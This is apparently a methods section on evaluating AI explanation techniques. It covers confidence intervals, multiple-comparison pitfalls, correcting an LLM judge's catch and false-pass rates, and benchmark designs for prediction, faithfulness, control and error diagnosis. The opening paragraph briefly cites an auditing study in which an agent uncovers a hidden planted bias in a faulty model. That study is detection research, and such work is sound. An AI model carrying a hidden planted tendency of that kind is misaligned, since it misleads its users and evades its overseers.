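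When two intervals overlap, the difference may still be real. In the AuditBench case described earlier, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with feature labels. The exact intervals, 0.2% to 30% and 25% to 75%, overlap. But if the labels made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would be only about 1.5% by Fisher's test. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration from 56 models and twelve tools, and some gaps of this size would probably occur by chance among so many comparisons.

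Choosing the best of several methods causes a similar problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages. The prompt that scored highest on 20 random messages was actually worse than another of the eight 43% of the time. A tester who tries eight explanation methods on 20 cases each should expect similar mistakes and should test the winner again on new cases.

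The intervals above also apply only to this one faulty model. Suppose the tester had instead run the agent four times on each of five faulty models, and the agent had succeeded in 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0 runs. The total would still be 15 of 20, but the explanation would have failed completely on one of the five models. To draw conclusions about faults in general, the tester needs to test more faults, because more runs on the same ones won't help much.

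### When a model grades the reports

The agent writes only 60 reports, so people should check whether each one names the right cause. A large benchmark may need a model to grade the reports, and that model's mistakes will change the results.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of the successful reports but wrongly passes 10% of the failures. Over many runs, the measured success rate will be:

measured rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

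If the true rates are 75% with the age explanation and 20% without it, the judge will report 70% and 26%. A true gap of 55 points shrinks to 44. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-pass rate)

For the age explanation, this gives (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.75. The denominator also measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no more likely to pass a success than a failure, in which case no correction can recover the true rate.

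The correction can make the comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between conditions. Reports written with the job explanation might be unusually specific and confident, so that the judge wrongly passes 30% of the failures among them. A true success rate of 15% would then be measured as 39%, and the false explanation would seem to beat having no explanation by 13 points. Correcting both rates on the assumption that the judge passes the usual 10% of failures would widen this spurious advantage to 16 points.

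Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind when comparing two language models on an exam. On biology questions, one judge's quality score was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model in a comparison, which for explanations means separately for each condition.

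Validating the judge takes five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a correct diagnosis, and adjust the judge's prompt on reports that will play no further part in the test.
2. Draw a random sample of the remaining reports from each condition.
3. Have two people grade the sample without knowing which explanation the agent had or what the judge decided. Record how often they agree and settle the differences.
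4. Calculate the judge's catch rate and false-pass rate for each condition.
5. Correct the measured rates, and report an interval that allows for the limited number of graded reports as well as the limited number of runs.

Arawjo advises grading at least 30 cases per condition and never fewer than 15. Even 30 is a small sample for estimating both error rates. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, a random sample of 30 reports will contain only about six successes, so the estimated catch rate will be very imprecise.

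With 100 graded successes and 100 graded failures, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an uncertainty of about 6 points either way for the judge in this example, no matter how many reports the judge scores. With only 20 runs, the uncertainty would be roughly 26 points either way, nearly all of it from the small number of runs, so more runs would help much more than more grading.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often call anything above 0.8 almost perfect. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In another example, with artificial data, a judge that favoured long answers hid a real improvement in a writing tool because the improved version wrote less.

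Arcuschin and colleagues checked their judge, which decides whether a model's reasoning cites a factor, on 100 cases that two people had labelled. The people agreed with a kappa of 0.74, and the judge was right 84% of the time. In most of its mistakes, the judge reported a citation where people saw none, so it would tend to miss hidden biases more often than report false ones. Knowing the direction of these errors is more useful than knowing only the judge's accuracy.

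### What changes from one use to the next

The bank can use the same model and the same two explanations throughout, but almost everything else about the benchmark has to change:

| | Prediction | Faithfulness | Control | Error diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Ordinary applications, plus cases where likely reasons disagree | Pairs of applications that differ in one factor | New applicants the change should affect, and others it shouldn't | Models with known faults, and sound copies |
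| Ground truth | The model's recorded decisions | Which changes alter the decision | Decisions before and after the change | The planted cause, or one that a repair has confirmed |
| Reader's task | Predict each decision | Work out which changes should matter if the explanation is true | Write an instruction or edit the model | Name the fault and its cause |
| Baseline | The same reader without the explanation | The same applications run again unchanged | A general request for fairness | The same agent without the explanation |
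| Score | Normalised gain | Share of decisions altered by each factor, compared with the reasons given | Improvement beyond the baseline, and side effects | Share of runs that name the right cause, and false alarms on sound copies |
| Typical false pass | A false reason that usually goes with the real one | A true but minor reason that leaves out the main one | A change that works for some other reason | A vague diagnosis, or one lucky guess among many |

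The faithfulness test requires the least from the reader. Once someone has worked out what the explanation implies, a program can make the changes and count the results. In the other three tests, a poor score may be the reader's fault, so the tester should include an explanation known to be true and relevant.

### Questions to ask about a published result

- Which of the four uses did the researchers test, and do their conclusions go beyond it?
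- How well did the reader do without the explanation, on the same cases and with the same time and tools?
- Did the test include cases that separate the stated reason from others that usually go with it?
- Could the reader make use of an explanation known to be true?
- How many different models, faults or inputs does the result cover, and how wide is the interval?
- How many methods and settings did the researchers try before choosing the ones they reported?
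- If a model graded the results, how often did it wrongly pass failures and reject successes in each condition?
- What else changed when the explanation was put to use, and did anyone check?
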